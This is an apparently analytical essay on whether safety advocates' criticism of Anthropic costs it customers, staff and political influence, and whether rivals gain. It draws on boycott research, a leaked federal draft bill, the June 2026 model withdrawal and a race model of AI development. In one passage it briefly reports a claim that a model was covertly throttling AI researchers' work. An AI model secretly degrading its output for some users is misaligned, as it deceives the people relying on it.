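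The warnings show that Anthropic considers damage to its reputation a plausible way to lose customers, but not that it has lost any. The State of AI points out that executives are legally liable for what they write in the list, which gives them a reason to be candid. But it also gives them a reason to mention anything that might conceivably go wrong, since investors can sue over a risk the company left out. Mowshowitz calls most of the text in such filings repetitious boilerplate.

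### What data would reveal a small loss

To test whether criticism drives away Anthropic's customers, a researcher would need to compare two groups that are alike except in their exposure to it. Contract renewals could provide these groups, because customers usually fix the dates months in advance. Those due to renew in the two weeks before Coxon's resignation should therefore resemble those due in the two weeks after. If noticeably more of the second group cancelled or cut their spending, and no rival released a major model in between, criticism would be a reasonable explanation.

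The comparison would need a lot of customers. A standard formula gives the number required in each group:

$$n \approx \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)]}{(p_2-p_1)^2}$$

Here *p*₁ is the share of customers who cancel without exposure to the criticism and *p*₂ is the share who cancel with it. The two numbers in the first bracket set the usual standards, a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real effect. Suppose that 2% of customers would normally cancel in a month, which is an invented figure:

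| Cancellations with criticism | Customers needed in each group |
|---|---|
| 3.0% | about 3,800 |
| 2.5% | about 13,800 |
| 2.2% | about 80,600 |

According to Benaich, Ramp's sample covers more than 85,000 businesses, which would include about 38,000 that pay Anthropic. Even if Ramp could divide all of those customers into two suitable groups, it could detect a rise from 2% to 2.5% but not one to 2.2%. The smaller rise would still matter if it lasted, because over a year the lab would lose an extra 2% or so of the customers it started with. In the earlier worked example, a loss of 5% to rivals was enough to cancel the benefit of making the lab 1% safer, so a loss of 2% would cancel a substantial part of it.

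Anthropic has better data than any outsider. It knows when contracts end, how much each customer uses Claude, and what departing customers tell its sales staff. An investigator with access to those records could check whether customers who mention safety behave differently from those who complain about price.

Share prices may become easier for outsiders to study. Before Anthropic went public, traders bet on its value in prediction markets, and Mowshowitz used those markets to estimate that the company's weak third quarter had lowered its value by about 4%. A researcher could look for a similar movement on 18 November, though few people trade in these markets and their prices are volatile. By late 2027, the shares will have traded for 239 days, the period King used to calculate a company's normal returns. If critics publish something new and damaging after that, on a day without a model release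 or a market slump, an ordinary event study could give at least a rough estimate of its effect on the share price.

Small effects on staff would be the hardest to find. If a lab has 1,000 researchers and ten normally leave each month, the number will often be seven or thirteen by chance. It would take several years of records to tell whether criticism had raised the average from ten to twelve. Job offers would probably be more revealing, because a lab makes many of them and candidates can decline more easily than employees can quit. If the share of candidates who turned Anthropic down rose after a wave of criticism, and rose most among those applying for safety jobs, that would be much better evidence of an effect than a famous resignation.

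## Whether criticism weakens a careful lab's political influence

Sales figures can't show whether criticism weakens a lab's political influence. The most relevant research outside AI is about American companies that activists have boycotted. In *Blacklisted Businesses*, McDonnell and Werner (2016) found that politicians distanced themselves from these companies by returning more of their campaign contributions, inviting them to fewer congressional hearings and awarding them fewer government contracts.

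### How politicians treat boycotted companies

McDonnell and Werner's explanation is guilt by association. A politician who keeps a company's donation, or invites its chief executive to a hearing, may appear to support the company. A boycott is a sign that some voters might object to that support.

In an earlier version that covers only donations, McDonnell and Werner (2015), in *Blacklisted Benefactors*, explain how they tested this. They searched the six largest US newspapers from 1990 to 2007 for boycotts of publicly traded companies and found 203 cases with complete financial data. They paired each target with a company that had escaped a boycott but was in the same industry, of similar size and similarly placed in Fortune magazine's ranking of admired companies. Then they compared the quarter before the boycott with the quarter after it, using difference-in-differences, the same method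 as in the research on Indonesian factories:

$$\text{effect} = (B_{\text{after}} - B_{\text{before}}) - (C_{\text{after}} - C_{\text{before}})$$

*B* is the share of the boycotted companies' contributions that politicians refunded, and *C* is the same share for the matched companies. Subtracting the change in *C* from the change in *B* removes the effect of anything common to both groups, such as an approaching election. The contributions came from political action committees, which collect money from a company's managers and shareholders and can give a candidate at most $5,000 per election.

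A boycott raised the share of contributions that politicians refunded by 1.6 percentage points, roughly doubling it. The sums are tiny, an extra $3,200 if a company's fund gave $200,000 in a quarter. But politicians rarely refuse money, so a refund is a fairly clear sign that they want to be seen keeping their distance from the company. McDonnell told Knowledge at Wharton that boycotted companies lost far more in contracts, the equivalent of roughly $167 million in a single quarter.

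The effect on refunds depended on the boycott and on the company:

| Refunds clearly rose when | Rise in refunded share (points) | No clear rise when |
|---|---|---|
| the six newspapers ran more than one article | 3.39 | they ran only one |
| voters had named the issue in Gallup's poll on the country's most important problem | 2.12 | they hadn't |
| activists targeted the parent company | 2.00 | they targeted a subsidiary or brand |
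| the company was missing from Fortune's list | 2.94 | it was on the list |
| the industry was unregulated | 1.81 | it was regulated |
| the company didn't publicize any good works afterwards | 2.11 | it did |

McDonnell and Werner compared each group with the matched companies rather than with the opposite group, so the contrasts between the left and right columns are less certain than they look. Giving in to the boycotters didn't help either. Refunds rose more at the companies that conceded, perhaps because conceding confirms that the activists had a point, though the result just missed statistical significance.

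Most of these conditions would make Anthropic vulnerable. It gets constant press, AI is on voters' minds, it has no parent company to hide behind, and its industry has little regulation. But the result for admired companies counts against premise 3, the claim that criticism hurts careful labs most. Politicians apparently gave companies with good reputations the benefit of the doubt. (The closing discussion in the 2015 version has this the wrong way round, contradicting its own results.)

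The comparison with AI has other weaknesses. Politicians avoid boycotted companies because they fear voters, and few voters have an opinion about responsible scaling policies. McDonnell also said the refunds came mainly from Democrats, whose supporters are more suspicious of business. If AI follows the same pattern, safety critics would mostly damage Anthropic's standing with one party.

The research also measures only visible ties. *Into the Dark*, a follow-up by McDonnell and Werner, found that boycotted companies' political funds gave less, while their chief executives gave more of their own money and the companies spent more on lobbying. Werner told Brooks in *Q&A* that the executives' families seemed to follow the same pattern. So a company that loses its seat at a public hearing may recover some of its influence in private, where critics can't watch it as easily.

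None of this shows that a rival gains, but McDonnell and Werner cite one study that comes close. Hiatt and Park examined applications to approve genetically modified plants and found that protests made regulators less likely to approve a product and more reliant on the support of powerful companies in the industry. If officials who hear attacks on Anthropic react the same way, they might pay more attention to Google or Meta. That would support premise 4 for political influence, although AI regulators can also consult many scientists who don't work for any lab.

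### Opponents who find Anthropic too cautious

Anthropic's biggest political setbacks have come from people who think it asks for too much caution. Axios reported that the Pentagon blacklisted the company in February 2026 after the two fought over military uses of Claude. In July Emil Michael, a top Pentagon official, said there was "no AI company more hostile to the warfighter" than Anthropic. McDonnell and Werner include lost government contracts among their measures of political damage, and Anthropic lost its Pentagon contract because it refused to relax its rules.

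Anthropic's opponents also accuse it of regulatory capture, which usually means that a regulator has come to serve the companies it oversees. They say the company exaggerates the danger of AI to get rules that smaller competitors can't afford to follow. David Sacks made this charge against Anthropic as the White House's AI czar. A draft executive order that leaked soon after California passed SB 53 similarly blamed such state laws on "sophisticated proponents of a fear-based regulatory capture strategy", according to *Here's the draft Trump executive order on AI*. The order didn't name a company.

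The July quarrel over open-weight models followed the same pattern. In *How Anthropic Became the AI Industry's Black Sheep*, an attack in The American Conservative, Bokhari (2026) objects that the mandatory safety tests Amodei wants could hold open models back even without a ban. Bokhari also quotes a viral summary of Anthropic's position: "Guns are dangerous, so only I should be allowed to have them."

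Axios blames this isolation partly on Anthropic's manner. The company is more willing than OpenAI to be openly confrontational, even when the two roughly agree. It had also accused Chinese labs of copying Claude by training their models on its output. Critics found that complaint awkward because Anthropic had paid $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit over pirated books.

On 7 December 2026, Amodei published a long reply to a critic, which the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技 printed in full translation in *一边训练Claude，一边给AI“踩刹车”？* (2026). He writes that parts of the government have treated Anthropic with hostility partly because it pushed for regulation and was willing to fight for it. He had good reason to blame the safety advocates he was arguing with too, but he doesn't claim that their attacks on the company caused the hostility.

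The timing also suggests that safety critics did not cause Anthropic's political trouble. Sacks and the Pentagon had turned against the company, and it was alone in its position on open models, before Coxon resigned in September and before the October leak. Safety advocates had by then complained on forums for years that Anthropic was advancing AI too fast, but that seems an unlikely reason for a defence official to blacklist it.

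### Whether opponents use the critics' words

Safety critics could still help a careful lab's political opponents. A senator who wants no AI regulation can tell colleagues that even people who fear AI don't trust Anthropic, which may persuade them more than another complaint from Nvidia.

There are few documented cases. The clearest is probably Guillaume Verdon's signature on the MisAnthropic Statement, since he wants AI development to go faster. Bokhari's report comes close to being another. He writes that Anthropic had to reverse a change to Fable 5 after AI researchers discovered that it was covertly throttling their work. The researchers were complaining that a product secretly worked worse for them, which isn't quite safety criticism. Bokhari uses their discovery to argue that Anthropic's guardrails make everyone less secure, a conclusion most safety advocates would reject.

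Sacks thinks Anthropic wants rules that burden its competitors, while safety advocates who attacked its draft bill thought the rules wouldn't burden Anthropic enough. The two camps sometimes sound alike, and a reader could easily mistake the MisAnthropic Statement's complaint about "self-serving regulation" for Sacks's charge. But the opponents were talking about regulatory capture a year before the statement came out, so they didn't need safety advocates to supply the idea.

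An opponent can reuse some criticisms more easily than others. Anyone can repeat the criticism that Anthropic broke a promise, but an opponent who wants no federal law has much less use for the complaint that Anthropic's proposed law is too weak.

### The draft bill that leaked in October

That complaint was the main one in the autumn's biggest policy dispute. On 16 October 2026 Politico reported that Anthropic had been showing members of Congress a confidential draft bill, which the company said was based on the Advanced AI Framework it had promoted since June.

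According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the draft bill would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of doing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model escaping its developer's control. Independent evaluators would examine the labs and report any such risk to the Commerce Department within 72 hours. The labs could pay these evaluators, as long as the payment didn't depend on the results.

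Hashim (2026) explains in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that Commerce could not then block the model itself. It would have to petition a federal court and make a detailed case separate from the evaluator's. The court would decide every question without deferring to Commerce or the evaluator, and would have to weigh the harm that blocking the model would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin pointed out that the draft didn't tell the court to weigh the harm of leaving the model available. He said the bill made him "viscerally angry".

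Anthropic's draft would have overridden the main state laws on frontier AI, including SB 53 in California, the RAISE Act in New York and SB 315 in Illinois. According to Anthropic, child safety laws, state rules on whistleblowers and ordinary state liability law would have survived. A rival federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, treated state laws in much the same way at the time, but Anthropic's draft went further by preventing state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk. Calvin concluded that the draft would probably make a dangerous model harder to stop than under existing law.

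Other critics focused on the evaluators. The FRONTIER Act would have set standards for them, whereas Anthropic's draft would let them certify themselves. Charlie Bullock, of the legal research group LawAI, predicted that evaluators would compete to offer labs the cheapest and least bothersome audits. Under the draft, Commerce could never set standards for evaluators or define what counts as a safe model, so only a new act of Congress could tighten the rules. Hashim found this indefensible when one of Anthropic's founders thought that AI might be fully improving itself within a year, though he preferred the draft to the FRONTIER Act on some points, such as lab security and the risks of automating AI research.

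Mowshowitz quotes the reply from Anthropic's Anthony Cimino, who said that any override of state laws should be "narrow, even scalpel-like" and that Anthropic would revise the text to match. He said states would keep an important role in setting standards for evaluators and in making sure that labs can shut a model down. He defended the use of courts because the power to halt a model is substantial and officials might abuse it, but agreed that the bar must not be so high that nobody uses the power. He also said that the casualty and damage thresholds came from California law and that it was probably time to look at them again.

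Mowshowitz welcomed some of this but rejected Cimino's comparison with emergency rules for workplace safety and chemicals. He argued that those are ordinary dangers, where a court can sensibly weigh harm against benefit. A mistake with frontier AI might be impossible to undo, so he wants the government to block first and argue in court afterwards. He did not think the draft was clearly better than passing nothing, given how much state law it would have overridden.

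Amodei went further than Cimino in his December post. He admitted that Anthropic shouldn't have packaged the text as something that looked like a complete bill, and that its language on state laws was too broad. He also said he had never read it, because the company wasn't making a serious push to pass it. He promised that Anthropic would support five measures:

- risk assessments inside each company
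- mandatory testing and audits
- evaluators based at the labs, with access similar to an employee's
- waiting periods to slow the use of AI to build better AI
- powers to delay or block a model on safety grounds

Federal rules, he wrote, should mainly set a floor that states can exceed.

Critics deserve some credit for Anthropic's change in position. Within three days of the leak, Anthropic had promised to change the part of the draft they attacked most, and by December its chief executive agreed with them about what was wrong with that part. This is evidence against premise 5, the claim that criticism does too little good to justify the harm it causes. But Anthropic was already turning Amodei's September ideas about slowing AI development into policy, so critics can't take all the credit. Anthropic has also only made promises so far. A better test will come when it has to choose between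 a strong bill and one that suits its own interests.

There is little sign of the loss of influence that premise 2 predicts. EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* (2026) reports that some congressional offices had asked Anthropic for the text, so the company still had attention in Washington after its summer of isolation. No one has reported that those offices stopped calling after the leak, but they would be unlikely to announce it, and two months is a short time in which to judge.

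### Enemies on both sides

Criticism from safety advocates might increase a careful lab's political influence. If some people want to halt frontier AI and others want no rules at all, a company that wants testing and audits looks moderate. Legislators might also trust Anthropic's warnings more if they could see that the safety movement isn't working for it.

*AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) gives the second idea some support. In it, Scott Alexander, a popular blogger, answers people who think AI companies invented the danger to raise their share prices or get rid of competitors. He points out that experts with nothing to sell are just as worried. In a survey of 1,580 researchers, most of them academics with no company ties, over half saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power. Others have risked their own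 money to issue warnings. Daniel Kokotajlo, for example, left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticize it, although refusing could have cost him $2 million in shares.

Alexander also shows that Amodei was worried about AI long before he had a company. In 2013, when Amodei didn't work in technology, he took part in a long debate about whether superintelligence might destroy humanity. In 2017, as an ordinary OpenAI employee, he told an interviewer he hoped AI developers could be made to cooperate on safety.

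Advocates who call Anthropic's bill too weak add to this evidence, because a front group would have praised it. But this mostly protects the movement's credibility. A suspicious official could accept that the scientists are sincere and still believe that Anthropic uses their fears for its own ends. Advocates who accuse the company of self-serving lobbying make the same claim, so their criticism could make Anthropic less credible even as it makes warnings about AI more credible.

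Looking moderate hasn't obviously helped Anthropic either. Safety advocates had been attacking it for at least two years by July 2026, and its opponents still treated it as the industry's extremist, though they may not have noticed the advocates' forum posts. The much louder criticism of the autumn will be a better test, but Anthropic has also asked for stronger regulation since then, which by itself makes it look less moderate.

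Amodei's account of how state laws get passed offers another reason to think that distance from the movement is useful. He says Anthropic concluded in 2024 that California's governor would almost certainly veto SB 1047 unless at least one large AI company was willing to be neutral about it. Anthropic was too small to count. Amodei spent weeks reading the bill, sounding out other companies and drafting alternatives, but the industry still thought the amended version too strict. According to him, Anthropic then sent a letter of cautious support, and he telephoned the governor. (Lansing remembers the company as an opponent of the bill.)

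Anthropic was much bigger by the time of SB 53, but its support apparently still wasn't enough. Amodei says the bill's author had to weaken it until another large company would at least stay neutral. If politicians already discount what Anthropic says because they see it as the safety movement's company, a public quarrel with the movement might make its support more persuasive.

Amodei thinks safety advocates did political damage, though not mainly by criticizing Anthropic. In his view, they pushed a version of SB 1047 that was too strong to pass and turned it into a fight between camps on social media, which unintentionally helped create the coalition against regulation that dominated AI policy in 2025 and 2026. This complaint applies equally to advocates who never criticize Anthropic. Amodei was closely involved and may be right, but he was also defending his own strategy, and large companies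 had plenty of other reasons to organize against regulation.

### Whether Anthropic's influence is worth protecting

Even if criticism does weaken Anthropic's voice, safety could gain or lose. The answer depends on what would become law without it.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a strong federal law would be worth 10 points to safety, the law Anthropic wants 4 points, and a law that only abolished state rules −5 points. If Anthropic's lobbying shifts one percentage point of probability to its own law, that raises expected safety by 0.09 points when the probability comes from the law that only abolished state rules, and lowers it by 0.06 points when it comes from the strong law. Anthropic's influence is then good for safety as long as less than 60% of the probability its law gains comes from the strong law.

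Amodei would say that the strong law was rarely an option. He says Anthropic spent most of 2025 and 2026 on defence, fighting several attempts in Washington to abolish state AI laws without replacing them and paying for a political effort against Leading the Future, a group that opposes regulation. He also says that the passage of SB 53 let Anthropic promote stronger bills in Florida, Tennessee, Utah, Louisiana and Massachusetts, and that the company played a key part in passing the country's strongest law, in Illinois. The October draft would have overridden that law.

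He also argues that a proposal which sounds weak may work better in practice. He says agencies that can block products at will often lack a disciplined process and approve them too easily, while agencies that must justify their decisions in court tend to be more rigorous. This is a reasonable argument for involving judges, but it doesn't explain why the draft told the judge to consider the harm of blocking a model and left out the harm of not blocking it.

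Supporters of regulation have trouble judging these trades even when no AI company wrote the bill. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (July 2026) called the Great American AI Act the best federal framework for frontier safety yet proposed. He still thought it would do more harm than good as written, because it overrode so many state laws.

The value of Anthropic's influence has probably changed with the politics. When the most likely federal law would have abolished state rules without replacing them, a large company lobbying against it was useful, and advocates had good reason not to weaken that company. By October 2026, Hashim thought there was a rare chance to pass strong legislation, and that Anthropic's draft could end that chance. An advocate who agreed with him would want Congress to pay less attention to Anthropic until the company asked for something better.

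## Who gains when a careful lab loses

Premise 4 says that diversion from careful labs to reckless competitors is high. Conlon and Mortimer (2021), in *Empirical Properties of Diversion Ratios*, define the diversion ratio as the switchers divided by the leavers:

$$D_{jk}=\frac{\text{customers who leave product } j \text{ for product } k}{\text{all customers who leave product } j}$$

Suppose 100 businesses cancel Claude. If 60 move to OpenAI, 10 move to xAI and 30 stop using AI, the diversion ratio is 60% for OpenAI and 10% for xAI. Economists call the remaining 30% diversion to the outside good, meaning those customers buy nothing in this market. Antitrust officials use diversion ratios to judge mergers. If most of one company's departing customers would go to the other, the merged company could raise its prices without losing much business.

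### How economists estimate diversion

Economists can watch what customers do after a price rise or ask them for their second choice. British merger officials ask shoppers where they would go if a store closed, because a small price rise would drive away too few people to survey.

Economists can also study what people buy instead of a product by removing it. In *An Experimental Approach to Merger Evaluation*, Conlon and Mortimer (2013) removed best-selling snacks from 60 vending machines in Chicago office buildings for two and a half to three weeks. When they removed Snickers and Peanut M&Ms, about two-thirds of the lost sales went to other snacks in the machines. The largest share, about 14%, went to Twix, which the same company makes.

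Even this simple experiment gave odd results. When Conlon and Mortimer removed a brand of cookies, 21% of the lost sales seemed to go to Sun Chips, a result they thought few industry experts would believe. Supply problems had made a popular popcorn scarce during the same weeks, so some Sun Chips buyers may have wanted popcorn. Total sales also often changed by more than 20% from one week to the next for reasons unrelated to the experiment.

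Diversion also depends on why customers leave. A driver put off by a $500 rise in the price of a Toyota Prius will probably buy another cheap, efficient car, but if the price doubled to $50,000, some might consider a luxury car. Similarly, a company that leaves Anthropic to save money might choose a cheap Chinese model, while one that leaves over a broken safety promise seems less likely to choose xAI.

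### Where Anthropic's customers and staff could go

There seems to be no published diversion ratio for Claude, but spending data gives some idea of its size. Ramp's *Anthropic's breakout month* (2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI each lost about 4% of their business customers a month, and that 79% of Anthropic's customers were also paying OpenAI. A business that pays both can drop Claude and move the work to its existing OpenAI account. Ramp's *The AI race has a new frontrunner but no clear winner* (2026) reports that by May, 43% of Anthropic's customers had switched to it from another vendor.

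For a rough estimate, suppose that businesses leaving Anthropic choose among its rivals in proportion to how many businesses already pay each one. Economists' simplest model of demand, the plain logit, makes this assumption. Ramp's figures are 40.6% for OpenAI and 6.3% for SpaceXAI in October, and 4.5% for Google in January. Based on these figures, about 79 of every 100 businesses that left Anthropic for one of these three would go to OpenAI, 12 to SpaceXAI and 9 to Google.

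OpenAI's real share could be higher, because logit models tend to underestimate how many people choose the closest substitute. In the vending machine experiment, a more sophisticated version of the model put diversion to Twix at 6.4%, less than half the measured figure. For a company that writes software with Claude, the closest substitute is probably OpenAI's coding agent. But the calculation leaves out Meta and the Chinese labs, and including them would lower OpenAI's share.

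American businesses mostly use Chinese models through platforms that offer many models, so Ramp's *Our latest data on China vs. the American AI Labs* (2026) treats use of these platforms as an imperfect proxy for use of Chinese models. In June, 5.8% of the businesses that spent money on AI used such a platform, up from 4.5% in January. Of those, 93.2% also paid Anthropic, so most were adding cheap models to Claude rather than replacing it. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis* reports that first-time buyers still chose American companies.

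This suggests that most businesses leaving Anthropic would go to OpenAI, and perhaps a tenth or a little more would go to reckless competitors. In the earlier worked example, a quarter of the lost activity went to reckless labs, which now looks rather high for American businesses.

There is much less evidence about staff. Google DeepMind's departing researchers have often gone to Anthropic, but that doesn't show where Anthropic's own researchers go. People who resign because they think the work is too dangerous seem unlikely to join xAI. Criticism may help competitors more by putting off potential recruits, since OpenAI can offer them similar work and pay.

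### The June withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

In June 2026 the US government unintentionally ran something like the vending machine experiment on Anthropic. Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June, and three days later the government ordered it to stop any foreign national from using Fable 5 or its less restricted relative, Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners inside the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (Willison, 2026) quotes the company's announcement that it had to disable both models for all customers. Its other models stayed available.

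Officials feared that hostile users could get past the models' guardrails, according to *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026). Dozens of security professionals disagreed in an open letter, quoted in Techdirt's *Apparently The Real Reason Anthropic’s Models Are Offline* (2026), writing that people could reproduce the worrying behaviour with OpenAI's GPT-5.5, older Claude models and even the Chinese model Kimi 2.7. White House officials also complained that Anthropic had asked a "radical Democrat" to review the problem. Safety campaigners played no evident part in the dispute.

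In late June the government let more than 100 American companies and federal agencies use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on 30 June, after 18 days, and Anthropic began restoring access the next day.

*Quantitative Analysis* (2026) examines who gained, using data from OpenRouter, a service that lets developers use hundreds of models through one account. It measures how many tokens, or fragments of text, developers sent to each company's models. The table shows each company's share of these tokens.

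| Company | 2–8 June | 9–15 June | 23–29 June | Change from 9–15 June, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 19.1% | 20.7% | 17.6% | −3.1 |
| OpenAI | 3.4% | 2.9% | 4.5% | +1.6 |
| Google | 10.5% | 8.7% | 7.3% | −1.4 |
| Z.ai | 0% | 0% | 6.7% | +6.7 |
| Xiaomi | 12.3% | 14.3% | 15.1% | +0.8 |
| DeepSeek | 28.9% | 24.5% | 22.1% | −2.4 |
| MiniMax | 12.0% | 15.6% | 11.3% | −4.3 |
| Tencent | 13.6% | 13.2% | 10.6% | −2.6 |

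*Quantitative Analysis* concludes that Z.ai, the Chinese developer of the GLM models, took most of what Anthropic lost, but the figures don't fit that conclusion well. If correct, it would be good evidence for premise 4, because Z.ai scored far below Anthropic in the Future of Life Institute's safety index.

Anthropic's traffic fell from 5.95 trillion tokens in the week of 9 June to 5.63 trillion in the week of 23 June, a loss of 0.32 trillion. Z.ai's new model, GLM-5.2, gained about 2.1 trillion. Dividing the gain by the loss gives a diversion ratio of more than 600%, but the ratio can't exceed 100%, so most of GLM-5.2's traffic must have come from somewhere else. If Anthropic had kept its 20.7% share of the growing market, it would have had about 1 trillion more tokens, which is still only about half of GLM-5.2's gain.

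The timing also suggests that launching a new model helped Z.ai. Its older model, GLM-5.1, had been handling about 63 billion tokens a day. (The weekly table seems to count only GLM-5.2.) In the three days after Anthropic turned Fable off, GLM-5.1 handled only 42, 36 and 50 billion tokens. The first two days were a weekend, but the third was a Monday. Z.ai's traffic jumped on 16 June, when the company announced GLM-5.2, which anyone could download and which cost a tenth as much as Fable. Fable's withdrawal may have made developers more eager to try GLM-5.2, but the launch alone could have produced most of the jump.

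OpenRouter's users are also unusual. Digital Today reported that DeepSeek, MiniMax and Xiaomi made the three most popular models on OpenRouter in mid-June, while the leading models from Google and OpenAI came 12th and 13th. OpenAI had less than 5% of the traffic there, although about 40% of the businesses in Ramp's data were paying for OpenAI's products. Developers who use OpenRouter can switch models easily, and many of them evidently like cheap Chinese ones.

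### What happened to business spending

Ramp's data doesn't show businesses leaving Anthropic in large numbers. In June, the share of businesses paying Anthropic rose by 1.4 percentage points to 42.4%, while OpenAI's share fell by 0.1 points to 39.5%. But, like the autumn figures, this count doesn't detect customers who kept Claude but moved some of their work elsewhere.

Slash, another company that handles business payments, tracks how much its customers spend, and its figures appear to show a large shift toward OpenAI. Slash's *Where Businesses Put Their AI Budgets in June 2026* (2026) reports that OpenAI received about 42% of spending on AI platforms in the 30 days to 24 June, up 31 points from its share over roughly the previous three months. Anthropic's share fell by about as much.

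The withdrawal can't plausibly explain all of this, because 18 of those 30 days came before it took effect. If OpenAI's share had stayed at about 11% for those 18 days, it would have needed nearly 90% of all spending over the next 12 days to average 42%. That is hard to believe when Anthropic was still selling every model except Fable and Mythos.

Companies also seem to have added OpenAI while keeping Anthropic. Among software companies and start-ups that spent significant sums on either lab, the share paying both rose from 9% in May to 23% in June, while the share paying only OpenAI fell from 34% to 29%.

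When the models came back, the shares moved in the opposite direction. Slash's *How Businesses Spent on AI in July 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic's share of spending rose from 47.6% in June to 67.9% in July, while OpenAI's fell from 49.9% to 30%. But total spending more than doubled, so OpenAI's sales to these businesses grew by about a quarter. Slash warns that a few large bills can change its figures a lot.

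One reason for the small losses is that few businesses had come to depend on Fable in three days. Demand was still low about a month after Fable's return, when it made up only 6% of the tokens that businesses bought from Anthropic and 11.4% of what they spent on its models, according to Ramp. Customers who missed Fable could also switch to Claude Opus, another Anthropic model. Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from $47 billion in May to $65 billion in July, according to Financial Times figures quoted by Willison (2026) in *Anthropic's best AI model struggles to attract users as cheaper tools thrive*.

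OpenAI might have gained more if it had been free to compete. Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that the government also asked OpenAI to limit its newest model, GPT-5.6, to approved partners. Customers looking for the best available American model therefore had fewer options than usual.

The episode gives little support to premise 4 among American businesses. Some developers on OpenRouter probably moved from Claude to Chinese models, but nobody can tell how many. The customers who lost Fable hadn't chosen to leave Anthropic, and many returned as soon as they could, whereas a company that leaves because it no longer trusts Anthropic might never return.

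### A race between two teams

A careful lab might lose part of its lead even if none of its customers went to a reckless competitor. In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman built a simple mathematical model of why that could be dangerous.

Several teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c* and chooses a safety level *s*, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for complete safety. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score finishes first. The winner's AI works as intended with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

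A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI succeeds and 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* measures enmity. A team doesn't care who wins when *e* = 0, and thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster when *e* = 1. Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium, where no team could do better by changing only its own safety level.

Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities. The leader's capability is 0.8, the rival's is 0.6, and enmity is 0.5. The rival can win only by setting its safety level more than 0.2 below the leader's. If the leader chooses *s*, the rival can expect a payoff of just under *s* − 0.2 if it lowers its safety enough to win, or 0.5*s* if it lets the leader win. The rival does better by winning only when *s* is above 0.4. The leader can therefore set its safety level as high as 0.4 without giving the rival a reason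 to undercut it, and at that level the chance of disaster is 60%.

In general, if the leader is ahead by Δ, its safety level is

$$s_{\text{leader}} = \frac{\Delta}{e}$$

up to a maximum of 1. The table shows the chance of disaster for different leads.

| Leader's lead | Enmity 0.25 | Enmity 0.5 | Enmity 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 60% | 80% | 90% |
| 0.2 | 20% | 60% | 80% |
| 0.4 | 0% | 20% | 60% |

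If Anthropic is ahead, critics who cut its lead from 0.2 to 0.1 raise the chance of disaster from 60% to 80% at the middle level of enmity. Someone who wants to spare Anthropic from criticism could reasonably cite this result.

But this calculation applies to any leader, careful or reckless. All the teams have the same preferences, and the leader takes more precautions only because its lead allows it to. Weakening a reckless leader would be just as dangerous, and weakening a careful lab in second place would make everyone safer by increasing the leader's lead. Critics who took this literally would always attack whichever lab was second, which nobody in this dispute recommends. They would also have to switch targets often, because first place changes hands so frequently.

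### Careful leaders and reckless rivals

To represent a reckless competitor, suppose instead that the rival chooses a safety level of 0.2 whatever anyone else does. Its score is then 0.4, and a leader with a capability of 0.8 can win with a safety level just under 0.4. If criticism reduces the leader's capability to 0.7, the leader has to lower its safety level to just under 0.3 to win, and the chance of disaster rises from about 60% to about 70%. If the rival wins, the chance is 80%. Against a rival like this, a larger lead for the careful lab reduces the danger.

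The result is quite different if the rival cares about safety but wants to win. Suppose the leader refuses to race and keeps its safety level at 1, while the rival again chooses the level that suits it best. The leader's score is −0.2, so the rival can win with a safety level just under 0.8 and has no reason to take more risk than that. The leader loses, but the chance of disaster is only about 20%, compared with 60% when both teams race.

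The case for keeping Anthropic at the frontier depends on its rivals being reckless even without competition from it. If OpenAI and Google cut corners mainly because Anthropic competes closely with them, a weaker Anthropic could let them be more careful, but it does more harm if xAI or a Chinese lab would cut the same corners regardless. Most of Anthropic's lost business would probably go to OpenAI, so how OpenAI would behave with less competition matters more than how xAI would.

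The number of teams matters too, as does what they know about each other. Armstrong and colleagues draw each team's capability at random between 0 and a maximum, μ. When μ is high, skill matters more than cutting corners, so the race is safer. Their formulas give these chances of disaster when μ is 2 and enmity is 1:

| What the teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, including their own | 0% | 60% |
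| Only their own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

A team that knows a rival is close behind has a reason to hurry, so information about rivals can make the race more dangerous. Frontier labs know a lot about each other, because they publish benchmark scores and can test each other's released models. Extra teams also add danger in most versions of the race. This supports the pause campaigners' case, since there would be one fewer competitor if Anthropic left the field. However, if Anthropic had been leading, the next two labs might be closely matched.

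### Whether Anthropic speeds up the race

The model can't represent the charge that Anthropic makes other labs go faster, because each team's capability stays fixed throughout the race. In reality, a leading lab can speed up its rivals by showing them what is possible, taking customers they then try to win back, and attracting investors to the whole industry.

A lab that brings a release forward by three months has to spend less time on some part of the work. Cutting time from product design may not make the public any less safe, but if the lab cuts safety testing, the competitor that hurried it has done real harm. Outsiders can rarely tell which the lab cut. OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 widely in July, within weeks of Fable's first release, but must have started work on it long before Fable appeared.

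The two-team example can show how large this effect would have to be. Suppose that a faster race gives researchers less time to learn how to make AI safe, so every team's precautions work only a fraction *k* as well as they otherwise would. This reduces the rival's payoff equally whether it wins or lets the leader win, so its decision doesn't change. The chance of disaster becomes

$$1-\frac{k\Delta}{e}$$

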